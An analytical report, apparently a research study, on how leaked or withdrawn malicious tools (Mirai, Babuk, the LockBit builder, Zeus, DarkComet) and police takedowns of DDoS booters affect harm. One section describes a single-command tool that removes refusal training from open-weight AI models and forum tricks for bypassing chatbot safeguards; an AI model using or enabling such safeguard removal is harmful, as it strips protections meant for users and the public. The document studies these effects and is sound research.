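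In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues counted infected devices by monitoring 4.7 million unused internet addresses, which the devices probed while searching for new victims. Mirai's probes had a peculiarity that made them easy to recognise, so the researchers could count the devices sending them each hour. They found between 200,000 and 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, a peak of 600,000 at the end of November, and about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

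The November peak came from a derivative run by someone other than the original author. On 26 November, this operator began exploiting a flaw in home routers, including those of Deutsche Telekom's customers, to reach new devices. The peak subsided soon after the company patched its customers' routers.

The number of operators grew far more steadily than the number of devices. Antonakakis and colleagues traced the control servers and found 33 clusters with no infrastructure in common, which suggests many independent operators. The original botnet dominated until early October, but two newer ones had overtaken it by the middle of the month. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one of these attacked Dyn, a company that directs traffic to many popular websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and PayPal hard to reach. That botnet showed no sign of technical development, yet it was the largest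 of all by the researchers' rough measure. Another operator kept adding passwords to his version and ended up nineteenth out of 33, so a technically new variant may have little practical importance.

In the longest systematic count, Cozzi and colleagues found 33,480 Mirai samples and sorted them into 386 candidate variants, 57 of them confirmed. New samples of a given variant kept appearing for 103 days on average, and for 661 days at most. The average variant had 39 samples and the largest had 776. The largest may have had more only because its operator recompiled it more often, so sample counts could overstate its importance.

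Individual variants were short-lived, but new ones replaced them. NSFOCUS's *Mirai Botnet's New Wave* reports that three Mirai-based families, hailBot, kiraiBot and catDDoS, were spreading quickly in September 2023, seven years after the release. Pulsedive's *The Operations of the Swarm* describes Mirai's offshoots as still responsible in 2026 for some of the largest attacks on record. It discusses Aisuru and its Android relative Kimwolf, whose control servers American authorities tried to take down in March 2026. Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from such attacks, attributes to them an attack that reached 31.4 terabits per second, about fifty times the size of the 2016 attack on the journalist's site.

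Pulsedive also gives a count of 116 branches among more than 21,000 samples, which Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* repeats as the number there are "now". The count comes from a 2018 conference talk, Liu and Wang's *How many Mirai variants are there?*, whose latest samples date from October 2018. The conference's listing for the talk (Qu and Wang, 2018) is dated 2023, which probably explains the mistake. The count is not evidence that Mirai is still multiplying, although other evidence shows that it is.

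In their talk, Liu and Wang also sorted the same 21,108 samples in several ways. They found 116 groups by branch name, 49 by encryption key and 206 by the combination of attack methods each sample supported. A few months earlier, the last method had given 126 groups for samples collected up to May 2018. Nearly half of the samples, 9,087, fell into a single cluster with one key, 19 branch names and 1,669 control servers. Since the program allows only 256 effective keys and operators seldom changed the one they inherited, the shared key suggests shared code. It does not show whether one very busy group was responsible or an author had sold or given the same package to many customers.

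The later customers need not have used Anna-senpai's original post. Liu and Wang mention that the developers of several variants, including MASUTA, OWARI and SORA, had also published their source code, and Cozzi and colleagues found the code of 50 Mirai variants in one online collection. By 2018 a newcomer could start from an improved descendant, so removing the original would have made little difference to him.

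### Babuk

In September 2021, a developer in the Babuk ransomware group leaked the source code of the group's builder, which could produce ransomware for Windows, network storage devices and ESXi. ESXi is VMware software that lets one physical machine run many virtual servers. It is a valuable target because an attacker who reaches it can shut down all those servers and lock their files at once.

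*Hypervisor Ransomware*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, found few signs that anyone had adapted the leaked Babuk code in the months up to early 2022, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and the occasional new strain for Windows. Between the middle of 2022 and the middle of 2023, however, the researchers identified ten ransomware families whose ESXi versions drew on Babuk, including programs from two established extortion groups, Play and Ransom House. They found them by searching for an ungrammatical message in the original source, "Doesn't encrypted files", and then compared each program with a copy of Babuk that they had compiled themselves. The search would have missed any program in which the grammar had been corrected, and SentinelLABS assumed that it had missed others.

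Part of the delay may reflect late detection. SentinelLABS noted that ransomware research concentrates on Windows, so developments on other systems can go unnoticed for some time. But some real delay is plausible, because source code takes work before it is useful. Conti, one of the largest ransomware groups of the time, may be an example. Its leaked chats show that around early 2021 it was struggling to get its ESXi program to work. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and an early prototype strongly resembles Babuk's code. SentinelLABS thinks Conti may have used the leak to solve its problem.

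Such resemblances do not prove that a program came from the leak. One program bearing the marks of REvil, a rival group, shares many function names with Babuk, but REvil's ESXi ransomware was reported in June 2021, three months before the leak. SentinelLABS could not establish a definite connection between that earlier ransomware and the Babuk-like program. It suggested that the groups might have hired the same contractor, or that there might have been smaller leaks earlier.

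Other reports had blamed Babuk's code for ESXiArgs, a campaign that hit many unpatched servers in February 2023. SentinelLABS compared the two programs and found almost nothing in common except an encryption routine that was already public.

### The LockBit builder

LockBit supplied ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and paid it a share. Cynet, a security company, dates the public leak of LockBit's builder to 21 September 2022, after a copy had reached researchers on 10 September. LockBit blamed an unhappy former programmer. The leak gave criminals a finished tool, whereas the Babuk leak gave them source code.

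Criminals used the leaked program immediately. Just after the leak, Kaspersky's incident team dealt with an intrusion in which the attackers had encrypted critical systems with LockBit 3.0. The ransom note came from a previously unknown group, the National Hazard Agency, and gave an email address instead of sending the victim to LockBit's own negotiation site. SC Media names Bl00dy, Buhti and GetLucky as other operations that used the program.

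Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* analysed 396 samples. According to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*, 312 of these came from the leaked builder. The rest came from unknown builders. Some of them dated from June and July 2022, before the leak, and were presumably the gang's own work. In 77 samples the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which Kaspersky took as a sign that outsiders had made them.

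Outsiders probably made between 77 and 312 of the samples. The lower figure is likely to be too low, because an outsider might keep the LockBit name if victims have heard of it and may be more willing to pay. The gang's own affiliates may also have produced some of the 312. The 396 samples can't be counted as separate attacks, because one run of the builder makes several versions of the same ransomware. Kaspersky's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* lists these versions, which include one with a password and one that loads directly into memory. The later article, from 2024, describes cases in Russia, Italy, Guinea-Bissau and Chile, so the builder was still in use more than a year after it leaked.

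Most of these attackers had left the settings at or near their defaults. The Mirai copyists changed more of what they copied. About half of the samples in the study by Cozzi and colleagues matched published source code at least in part, but only 740, less than 1% of the total, matched it completely. A builder tends to produce many near-identical programs at once, while source code produces more varied descendants more slowly. Counting variants will therefore understate the effect of a leaked builder.

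### Four rates that cannot be compared

The table sets the four leaks side by side. The rates are simple divisions of a count by the time it covers.

| Leak | What escaped | First derivative | Count | Rough rate per year | Latest activity reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, May 2011 | Full source code | Within three months, or before the public leak | 3 named kits, without Gameover | 1 | At least May 2014 |
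| Mirai, September 2016 | Full source code | Within about two weeks | 57 confirmed variants in 23 months | 30 | 2026 |
| Babuk, September 2021 | Source code of a builder | A few strains by early 2022 | 10 families attacking ESXi, mid-2022 to mid-2023 | 10 | At least mid-2023 |
| LockBit 3.0, September 2022 | Ready-made builder | Almost immediately | 4 named outside groups in about a year | 4 | At least 2024 |

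The Mirai and Zeus figures count different things, so they don't show that Mirai's release was thirty times as productive as the Zeus leak. The Zeus figure counts only commercial kits well known enough to have a name, and there were others. The Mirai figure counts versions of a program that differ in their functions, many of which would never have been given their own name. The Babuk figure covers only one of the three kinds of target that the leaked code could attack, and it starts when the new families began to appear. Measured from the date of the leak, the rate drops from 10 a year to about 6. The LockBit figure counts groups of people using a program.

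The yearly rate of new Mirai derivatives varies by a factor of eight depending on what is counted. Over roughly the same two years, there were about 24 a year by encryption key, 30 by confirmed variant, 56 by branch name, 99 by attack method and 201 by candidate variant. None of these counts is wrong, so a writer could make the release look harmless or catastrophic by choosing among them.

Researchers also look harder in some cases than in others. Only 363 of Cozzi and colleagues' more than 93,000 samples came from before Mirai's outbreak in October 2016. By 2018, about 7,800 new samples were arriving each month. They attribute the rise partly to the availability of source code and partly to the spread of honeypots, decoy devices that researchers set up to attract malware. With more decoys, researchers would collect more samples even if criminals did nothing new.

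The last column is the least reliable. Except for Mirai, the dates show when somebody last looked and reported, so they give only a minimum for how long a lineage survived. None of the four leaks has a documented end.

### More attacks, or the same attacks with different code?

A criminal who uses leaked code might otherwise have written his own, bought a kit, or not attacked anyone. The leak added an attack only in the last case. To tell whether a leak added attacks, a researcher would need the number of attacks before and after it, and a similar group of targets that the leaked tool could not reach, for comparison. None of the studies of these four leaks has both, and the evidence they do have is mixed.

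The argument that the Zeus leak led to extra attacks rests on price. A kit that had cost up to $10,000 became free, and its first derivative, Ice IX, sold for $1,800, so criminals who could not afford the original could now take part. But Zeus was already the main tool for online-banking fraud, and some buyers of Ice IX would have used something else. The sources contain no count of thefts that separates those buyers from the criminals who could not have taken part before.

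The users of the LockBit builder would probably have found other ransomware if it had not been available. An attacker has already broken into the network by the time he runs ransomware, and the National Hazard Agency's intrusion followed methods typical of the main ransomware groups. The builder may have made more difference in Russia and other countries of the former Soviet Union, where LockBit forbade its affiliates to attack but outsiders used the builder to do so. Those victims would have been safe from LockBit's own affiliates, though outsiders might still have attacked them with another program.

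The evidence that a leak increased attacks is somewhat better for Babuk, because its code supplied something scarce. SentinelLABS noted that few ransomware developers had experience with Linux, the kind of system on which ESXi ransomware runs, and that the leak let groups attack ESXi servers when they might not have managed to write a working program themselves. Conti's long struggle supports this. But ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit all had ESXi ransomware with no obvious resemblance to Babuk, so groups were moving towards these servers regardless of the leak. The leak probably brought in smaller groups and sped up some larger ones, but nobody has counted the resulting victims.

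There is strong evidence that Mirai operators competed for a limited supply of devices. SecurityWeek's *Mirai Increasingly Used for DDoS Attacks After Source Code Leak* reports that Level 3 found Gafgyt, an older program of the same type, on nearly a quarter of Mirai's devices. Mirai kills rival programs on the devices it infects, including other versions of Mirai. Operators also attacked one another, and of the 93 groups of control servers that Antonakakis and colleagues distinguished by their attack commands, 26 were targets of a Mirai attack. When many operators compete for the same cameras and routers, each new one takes some of its devices from the others, so the total number of infected devices grows much more slowly than the number of operators.

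Still, the total number of infections did grow for a time. Anna-senpai said his botnet was shrinking when he published the code, but two months later Mirai infections had reached 600,000 because someone else had thought to attack a new kind of router. He might have had the same idea, but he had announced that he was leaving the business. The attacks on Dyn and on Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company that was attacked 616 times, came from botnets other than his. By the end of February 2017 there were fewer infected devices than before the release, but several times as many people were able to use them. Antonakakis and colleagues logged 15,194 attacks over those five months. Their log begins on 27 September 2016, three days before the code came out, so it has almost no earlier period for comparison.

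## Does a leak spread skill, or only tools?

A leak can pass on a working tool, the knowledge to operate it, and the ability to improve it. The tool spreads most easily because anyone can copy a file in seconds. Operating it may require running a server, getting the malware onto strangers' computers, and turning stolen data into money. Improving it requires understanding the code well enough to change it when defenders adapt.

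Withdrawing a tool achieves less if skill has spread along with the code. A developer who withdraws a tool stops distributing and working on it, but cannot make anyone forget how to use it. People who have the escaped code but not the skill depend on someone more skilled, so losing the developer's support will hurt them, while those who also have the skill can carry on by themselves, as BC Security did with PowerShell Empire.

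### Ransomware for beginners

Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, argued in 2023 that leaks had put ransomware within reach of people with almost no expertise. Someone using a builder does not even need a compiler, the software that turns source code into a program. Altering and compiling source code takes more skill, but the group thought minimal programming knowledge was enough.

The group cited several newcomers as evidence. From December 2022, an unknown attacker targeted individuals and smaller companies with a program made with Xorist, a leaked builder. In 2023, several new strains appeared that were made with Yashma, a rebranded version of a leaked builder. The operators of these and similar strains asked for between $3.50 and $4,390, while established gangs typically ask for millions. The group took the low demands as a possible sign that the operators worked alone or were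 new to the business.

The demands are the strongest part of this evidence, since a crew that had broken into a large company would be unlikely to ask for only $3.50. They also show how little the newcomers had gained. A builder lets them lock files, but it doesn't get them into a hospital's network, and million-dollar ransoms depend on that access. One of the examples, RA Group, did attack manufacturers, insurers and drug companies in several countries with a program derived from Babuk. Its members must have already known how to break into companies, or paid someone who did.

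These examples also don't show that the newcomers would otherwise have stayed out of ransomware. Hidden Tear had been free since 2015, and Cisco Talos didn't report how many attacks beginners carried out or what they had done before. It also listed ESXiArgs as a descendant of Babuk, which SentinelLABS's comparison does not support. The evidence does support the claim that leaks let unskilled people produce ransomware, and Kaspersky's finding that most users of the LockBit builder barely changed its settings also fits that claim. There is much less evidence that leaks turn unskilled people into capable attackers.

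### What Zeus users asked one another

Forum conversations about Zeus show more directly what beginners lacked. To target a particular bank, each user needed a configuration file that listed the websites to watch, the data to collect, any changes to make to the pages victims saw, and the address where the malware should send the results. Much of the difference between users of the same version came from the quality of their configuration files, since their malware was otherwise nearly identical.

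For *Configuring Zeus* (2017), Hutchings and Clayton searched an archive of about 120 criminal forums for public messages about these files. Investigators had obtained the forums through seizures, takedowns and leaks. Hutchings and Clayton found 65 messages on nine forums, dated from November 2008 to October 2012. Of these, 39 were in English, 22 in Russian and four in German. They read the messages closely and did not try to measure anything, which suits such a small number.

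In the earliest exchange, from 2008, a user had Zeus but no configuration file and asked where to find one. Somebody replied the same day with what looked like a ready-made list of 162 targets, mostly banks. The list included WebMoney, a Russian payment service that criminals used to pay one another, so anyone who used the whole list might have stolen from his own suppliers. Another beginner asked whether he had filled in his file correctly. Nobody answered, so he worked it out and posted the solution the next day for other "newbies". Someone else had built the malware and tried it on a friend's computer, but asked for help because the infected machine did not appear in his control panel. A previous helper replied, complaining that he had not received his side of the deal.

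Others took configuration files from rivals. Zeus encrypted these files, but in September 2009 a security researcher published a program to decrypt them, and a link to it soon appeared on a Russian-language forum. In 2010 the researcher published another program for the next version of Zeus. A link to it appeared on one forum the next day, and a tutorial in Russian appeared on another four months later. These programs gave users other people's work without the understanding behind it, and users disagreed about how valuable that was. One passed on the advice that it was better to write a new file from scratch than to collect pieces that nobody understood.

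These exchanges support an earlier statistical study by Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, which Hutchings and Clayton summarise. That study covered 11,000 configuration files from 2,131 botnets between January 2009 and March 2013. In an average month Zeus users attacked 601 web domains, and all but 119 of these had also been targets the month before. That alone doesn't prove copying, because thieves working separately would also choose the same large banks. But the files also shared much of their content, and the forum messages show people sharing, selling, trading and stealing them. Few users seem to have added much to the files they received, and Hutchings and Clayton suspect that Zeus users attacked a limited number of websites because the files were hard to write.

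The public leak in 2011 of the complete source code of Zeus, the most successful banking malware of its time, did not remove this difficulty. One forum member wrote that he had tried the leaked code on his own computer. The program he built seemed to infect the machine, but again the machine did not show up in the control panel. He proposed that members pool their ideas.

Shortly after the Zeus leak, an advertisement offered a botnet that was already installed and configured, with hosting, a tutorial and a thousand infected computers, for $250 including the first month and $50 for each month after that. In 2009 a seller had asked about $4,400 for the Zeus builder. The two offers are not equivalent, since the later customer rented a place on someone else's system, but a person with no skill and little money could now run Zeus. Because the leak had made the software free, sellers charged for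 operating it, and a few skilled people were enough to serve many customers who never learned to do it themselves.

Zeus users probably needed less help than these conversations suggest. Experienced criminals had less reason to ask questions in public, and they could talk in private channels that Hutchings and Clayton could not search. Some users also deleted their messages once they had an answer. The messages are better evidence of how beginners learned than of how many beginners there were.

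### Mistakes that travel with the code

Copied errors are another sign of how well people understand what they reuse. Many users of Hidden Tear kept its weak encryption, and *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found similar inheritance in much older code. The study collected the source code of 6,032 Windows malware programs from GitHub and used an automatic checker to look for programming errors in those written in C and C++. Of the 20 programs that reused the most code from Mydoom, an email worm from 2004, 65% contained an error that appeared in 7.1% of all the C and C++ programs, and 70% contained another that appeared in 30.6% overall.

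The researchers had already excluded copies with only trivial changes, such as new variable names, so whoever wrote these 20 programs had probably done some real work on the code and still left the errors in. Some programmers may not have understood what they copied. Others may have noticed the errors and not cared, since there is little reason to fix an error that does not stop the malware from working. Twenty programs, picked because they copied so much, are also weak evidence about malware in general.

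Some of Mirai's copyists were more visibly careless. In July 2018 somebody using a new Twitter account published the source code of seven Mirai variants, and Avast's *Seven new Mirai variants and the aspiring cybercriminal behind them* compares them with the original. Most of the changes were to names, password lists and lists of rival connections to block. One variant, Tokyo, still had Mirai's default branch name. Another contained the nickname of a 13-year-old known for building his own botnet. Avast's analysts found nothing really new in any of the variants and called it "laughably easy" to make them.

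Yet even these small changes could let a variant break into different devices. The Saikin variant had 80 passwords, only four of which came from Mirai's original list of 62. Its author needed to know which passwords manufacturers had left on their products, but hardly needed to understand the program. A copyist may therefore extend the reach of malware without being able to improve its code. In the same investigation, Avast's analysts found a directory that held Mirai variants together with compilers and tutorials. The person who signed it also sold a service that set up botnets for others. A newcomer who found that directory received much of the knowledge that the Zeus users had to ask others for.

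### Skill in a single command

It is a short step from a tutorial to a program that does the work itself, as happened with generative AI. Developers of open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, and some people modify the models to undo that training. This required a working knowledge of the models' internals until November 2025, when a tool appeared that does it with one command.

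The best figures are in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. People published about 89 newly modified models a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Over those later months, the cumulative number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055, an increase of more than 90 a month, compared with about 29 a month before.

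One programmer had put his expertise into software, which let several hundred people get a result that had previously taken specialised study. Like a malware builder, the command lets its user repeat the result on one model after another without learning why it works. The tool also seems to have kept people interested, since 48.7% of its users stopped after publishing one model, compared with 69% to 75% for some older methods.

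The tool does not explain the whole increase. 10a Labs attributed 54% of the new models in early 2026 to it. If that share held throughout the period, people made about 183 models a month with the tool and 155 without it. The 155 alone is well above the earlier rate of 89 a month. About a fifth of all the models carry no sign of how they were made, so people may have made some of the 155 with the tool too. But general interest and the supply of good models to modify were probably growing as well.

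A larger supply of modified models also did not lead directly to more use. 10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that relied on such models and found that the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise sped up in mid-2025, several months before the tool existed. The company thinks the rise followed as models became easier to install, which depends on people who repackage them for ordinary computers. It used an AI model to class a quarter of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but nobody checked the results against human judgements.

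### What criminals do with AI

Two large studies of criminal forums in 2026 found that general-purpose AI had helped unskilled criminals much less than many people had expected. If software can substitute for expertise, such AI should help them more than any builder does, because it can write code, explain errors and answer questions.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) concluded in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier for newcomers. Beginners got little out of coding assistants compared with the ready-made scripts that already circulated on underground forums. People who could already program saved time, mainly on ordinary tasks they would once have looked up. The study used a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began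 between November 2022 and December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and read 3,203 for themes. In addition, one researcher read more than 20,000 others.

Chatbots marketed for crime attracted great curiosity but had little practical success. Most of the discussion was requests for free access, speculation about the future, and complaints that the code did not work without expert help. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known trick. Members mocked a user who posted a guide to disguising malware with AI, and one replied that a security analyst would celebrate if criminals really worked like that.

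The researchers' explanation recalls the Zeus messages. Much of what newcomers want from a forum is company, status and a shared identity, which a chatbot doesn't provide. A lack of technical skill also seldom held these businesses back, because most cybercrime already ran on pre-made code. The hard parts were finding customers, avoiding bans and getting the money out. A tool that makes code easier to write will therefore make little difference to people whose problems aren't technical.

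Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026, by which time coding with AI had become ordinary on many forums. Newcomers still complained that they could not get useful results from it, and many people announced a finished project but then could not make money from it. The researchers found no sign of major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime. However, they studied only open forums, where successful criminals may keep quiet, and the models have improved considerably since July.

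The other study, *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), covers nine fraud communities on one large dark-web forum from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers searched 373,024 posts and comments for 32 AI-related expressions and found them in 1,102, or 0.30%. Monthly mentions rose about twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But 62% of the mentions came from the hacking community, and even there they appeared in only 1.04% of the content. In eight years, the community that discusses attacks on banks produced three mentions, and the money-laundering community produced five.

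A share of 1% seems too small for Sundriyal and colleagues to describe AI as saturating the communities where people exchange knowledge. Their count probably understates how much people discuss AI, because their list of terms omits "AI" on its own, and it also misses anyone who uses a chatbot without mentioning it. Criminals also use AI in places that neither study could observe. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI, with reported losses above $893 million. Hughes and colleagues think such operations are more professional than the forums they read. If so, the clearest gains from AI have gone to people who were already good at fraud.

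Harms that need no business behind them are an exception. Hughes and colleagues quote a 2023 advertisement in which a forum member offered to turn a photograph of any woman into a nude for a dollar. People would pay for such a picture only if they could not easily make one, so the advertisement shows that a barrier existed and that a dollar was enough to get past it. The researchers suggest tracking these prices over time as a sign of how well safeguards work. The prices could also help estimate friction after a withdrawal. If the price of a fake image rose when a developer retracted a model, the withdrawal would have made the images harder to get, at least for people who bought them.

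### What a withdrawal takes back

DarkComet shows how these parts separate when a developer withdraws a tool that beginners can use. It is a remote access trojan, a program that lets its operator watch and control someone else's computer, including the camera. Its developer gave it away on an official website. In July 2012, after the Syrian government had used it against dissidents, he stopped offering downloads and ended all support.

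DarkComet and the knowledge of how to use it both remained available after its withdrawal. Forum members shared it bundled with other malware, and YouTube had plenty of tutorials. Four years later, Farinholt, Rezaeirad and colleagues, in *To Catch a Ratter*, collected 19,109 samples and found 9,877 controllers, the programs operators run at their end. DarkComet was still one of the five most common programs of its kind among files submitted to VirusTotal. Even unsophisticated operators could use its point-and-click interface. When the researchers let operators into decoy computers, 61% of the sessions included an attempt to use the webcam. Spying on a victim this way did not require the servers and money launderers that Zeus users had needed.

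Some of the same researchers returned to DarkComet in December 2018. Over seven months, Farinholt, Rezaeirad and colleagues (2020, *Dark Matter*) monitored about 500 active controllers each week. The records they downloaded from these machines covered more than five years and at least 57,805 victims. Nobody has a comparable figure for the period before the withdrawal, so we cannot tell from these numbers whether it reduced the harm, only that a great deal of harm continued.

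When DarkComet's author withdrew it, users lost his future work on it. The program has a flaw, already published by other researchers, that lets an infected computer fetch any file from the operator's machine, including the database of victims. More than six years after support ended, Farinholt and colleagues could still use the flaw to obtain these databases from 3,518 of the 6,035 live machines they contacted, and network problems caused most of the failed downloads. Only 16.5% of the machines used a known service that could hide their location. The operators could run the program, but apparently few could repair it or protect themselves. If the author had kept working on it, he might have fixed the flaw, and the researchers would then have known far less about the victims. However, the flaw did not prevent operators from spying on victims through their cameras.

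Model files lose their developer's support in a similar way. Hughes and colleagues found that tricks for bypassing the safeguards of hosted chatbots usually stopped working within a week or a few days, because the companies kept changing their systems. Forum members therefore turned to open models on their own computers. The tricks kept working there, but the models were slower, generally much worse, and "frozen in time". When a developer withdraws an open model, its users are also left with a model that still works but doesn't improve, unless someone else supplies the next version.

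The one-command tool would probably fare much the same if its author withdrew it. Existing copies would still work on the models they support today. Later models might require changes to the tool that most people who joined after November 2025 could not make. But the earlier producers had modified models for almost two years without the tool, so any of them might publish a replacement.

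## What do police takedowns achieve when code and know-how survive?

When police seize a criminal service, they take its web address and often its servers, and sometimes arrest the people who run it. They cannot take the copies of the software that other people hold, or what those people have learned. A developer who withdraws a tool has less power, since they can close their own site but cannot arrest anyone. If harm returns within weeks of a large police operation, a developer has little reason to expect withdrawal to achieve more.

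The best evidence concerns booters, sites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, the kind of flooding attack that Mirai's operators carried out. Subscriptions cost from a few dollars to about $20 for a month of unlimited use. An attack usually lasts five to ten minutes, enough to knock a home connection or an unprotected server offline. Many customers are teenagers who want to throw an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam. *Booting the Booters*, a 2019 study of earlier police action by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, reports that the source code of many booters has leaked. An operator who loses a site can therefore set up another, and customers can start their own, as many operators did.

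### Two rounds of seizures

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains (web addresses) belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. Police arrested six people in the United States and an 18-year-old in Britain. On 5 May 2023 the authorities seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had lost a domain in December and come back. Britain's National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which let visitors register and then warned them that they were breaking the law.

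Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effects of both rounds in *Assessing the Aftermath*. Some of them had helped the police by testing booters and ranking them by size, so they were not independent of the operation, but that work gave them data nobody else had. Visitors to seized sites landed on a warning page that the researchers hosted, and they logged 20.7 million requests to it by the end of July 2023. For traffic before the seizures, and to sites that returned under new addresses, they used estimates from the analytics company Similarweb. These were lower than their own counts but rose and fell with them (correlation 0.81).

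The researchers counted attacks in four ways, because each source misses some. Hopscotch and AmpPot are networks of decoy servers that record reflection attacks, the type most associated with booters. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. This relies on UDP, an internet protocol that does not check who sent a message. The security company Netscout supplied alerts from its customers' networks, which also cover attacks over TCP, the other main protocol. Most booters also display a running total of their attacks to impress customers, and the researchers copied the totals of 207 booters every Monday. Collier and colleagues had tested earlier totals, which criminals might inflate, and found that they varied as genuine counts do.

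Attack numbers follow the school holidays and drift up or down over the years, so a comparison of the week before a seizure with the week after would be unreliable. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which takes the trend and the usual pattern of the year, predicts what would have happened without the event, and measures the gap. In simplified form, their model for week t is:

log(expected attacks) = a + b·t + s(month) + c·D(t)

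Here a is the starting level, b is the growth rate and s(month) adjusts for the time of year. D(t) is 1 during the weeks in which a seizure may have had an effect and 0 otherwise. c measures the effect, and e^c − 1 converts it to a percentage change. In the Hopscotch data, c was −0.499 for the December seizures, so attacks were 39% below the level the model predicts without them.

The table converts all the published coefficients in this way. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

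| Source of counts | Christmas 2021 (no seizures) | December 2022 seizures | May 2023 seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | −37%* | −39%* (−62 to −3) | +27% (−27 to +121) |
| AmpPot | +24% | −43%* (−63 to −13) | −33% (−58 to +9) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −18%* | −16%* (−26 to −4) | +3% (−10 to +17) |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | −20%* | −1% (−8 to +6) | +3% (−4 to +11) |
| Booters' own totals | −9% | −13%* (−20 to −5) | 0% (−9 to +9) |

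Vu and colleagues report that global attack volume fell by 20 to 40% after the December takedowns, for about six weeks at most. By February 2023 the Hopscotch count had passed its earlier level. A fall of that size for six weeks is equivalent to 1.2 to 2.4 weeks without any attacks, or 2 to 5% of a year's total.

Even this may overstate what the seizures achieved. The previous Christmas, when police had seized nothing, attacks fell by about as much in the Hopscotch data and slightly more in Netscout's. The other two sources show no clear fall in 2021, and Netscout's UDP count reached its lowest point after the seizures, so the police probably caused part of the drop. But the data cover only two Christmases, and the researchers treat their estimate as an upper bound. They also chose the length of each window partly by testing which fitted best, which tends to make a drop look larger.

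The May round had no detectable effect. The decoy networks are too noisy to rule out a large fall, since AmpPot's interval runs from a 58% fall to a 9% rise. The other two sources are more precise and make a global fall of much more than 10% unlikely.

### Sites returned without their customers

Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 returned, after a median of 19 hours. All 11 seized in May returned, after a median of 42 hours. Most of the returning sites used nearly the same name with a different ending, such as .net instead of .com. The nine that lost domains in both rounds typically had the second replacement running within an hour of registering its address, so they had evidently kept their software and needed only a new address.

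Most of their customers did not follow them to the replacement sites. The seized sites had together received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the seizures, the replacements were getting about 5,000, and Vu and colleagues put the loss at 80 to 90%. The May seizures then cut visits to the replacements by 70%, but traffic recovered in two weeks. By the end of September 2023, all the domains in the study, old and new, together received about 4,000 visits a day.

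The number of attacks nevertheless returned to its previous level. Two large booters, which together accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, had survived both rounds, but they grew at the same pace as before. The recovery came from small booters set up since then, none of which gained much of the market. Some customers may also have turned to other kinds of attack. In the terms of the report's model, friction at the seized sites was very high, and displacement made up for nearly all of it within six weeks. Counting only visits to the seized booters and their replacements would have made the operation look like a lasting success.

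Extra obstacles ought to deter visitors like these. Fewer than 3% hid their internet address behind a public proxy, and none used Tor, an anonymity network. Three quarters of the addresses that reached the warning page had tried only one seized site. But a small number of regular customers may place most of the orders, so a booter could lose most of its visitors and still carry out most of its attacks.

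Some orders came from smaller booters, which buy capacity from large ones and whose websites pass on each customer's order automatically. These orders kept arriving at the seized addresses at first but fell by about 80% within a week, probably because most resellers had noticed and switched suppliers. One customer, possibly a reseller, was still sending hundreds of orders a day months later, apparently without realising that they had no effect.

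The 23 booters that never returned are the closest parallel to a developer withdrawing a tool. Two of their operators said they were quitting, and the rest went quiet. One wrote the day after the seizures that the income was "risky and unsustainable", and in March 2023 an operator advertised his booter's source code for sale. A buyer could have reopened the business under another name. Several other booters had closed voluntarily a few weeks before the police acted, and nobody knows whether their customers stopped or moved to other booters.

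### Adverts and earlier takedowns

Collier and colleagues applied the same kind of model to reflection attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. They found five periods when attacks fell well below the prediction, and each coincided with a publicised event. The table adds the December 2022 seizures for comparison. Its last column multiplies the fall by its duration to give the number of weeks' worth of normal attacks avoided.

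| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks' attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of Mirai's authors, autumn 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
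| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | up to 6 weeks | 1.2–2.4 |

Searching for drops first and then for an explanation makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a cause. Several other arrests and sentences in the same years had no visible effect, and Collier and colleagues conclude that court cases do not reliably reduce attacks. Their evidence of an effect is better for the events that hit many booters at once.

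HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed its booter advertising section after its owner spoke by phone with an FBI agent. The closure didn't directly take any booters offline, but customers lost the place where they had found and compared them. A replacement forum attracted only about 800 members before it also closed. The effect of the HackForums closure lasted longer than that of any seizure.

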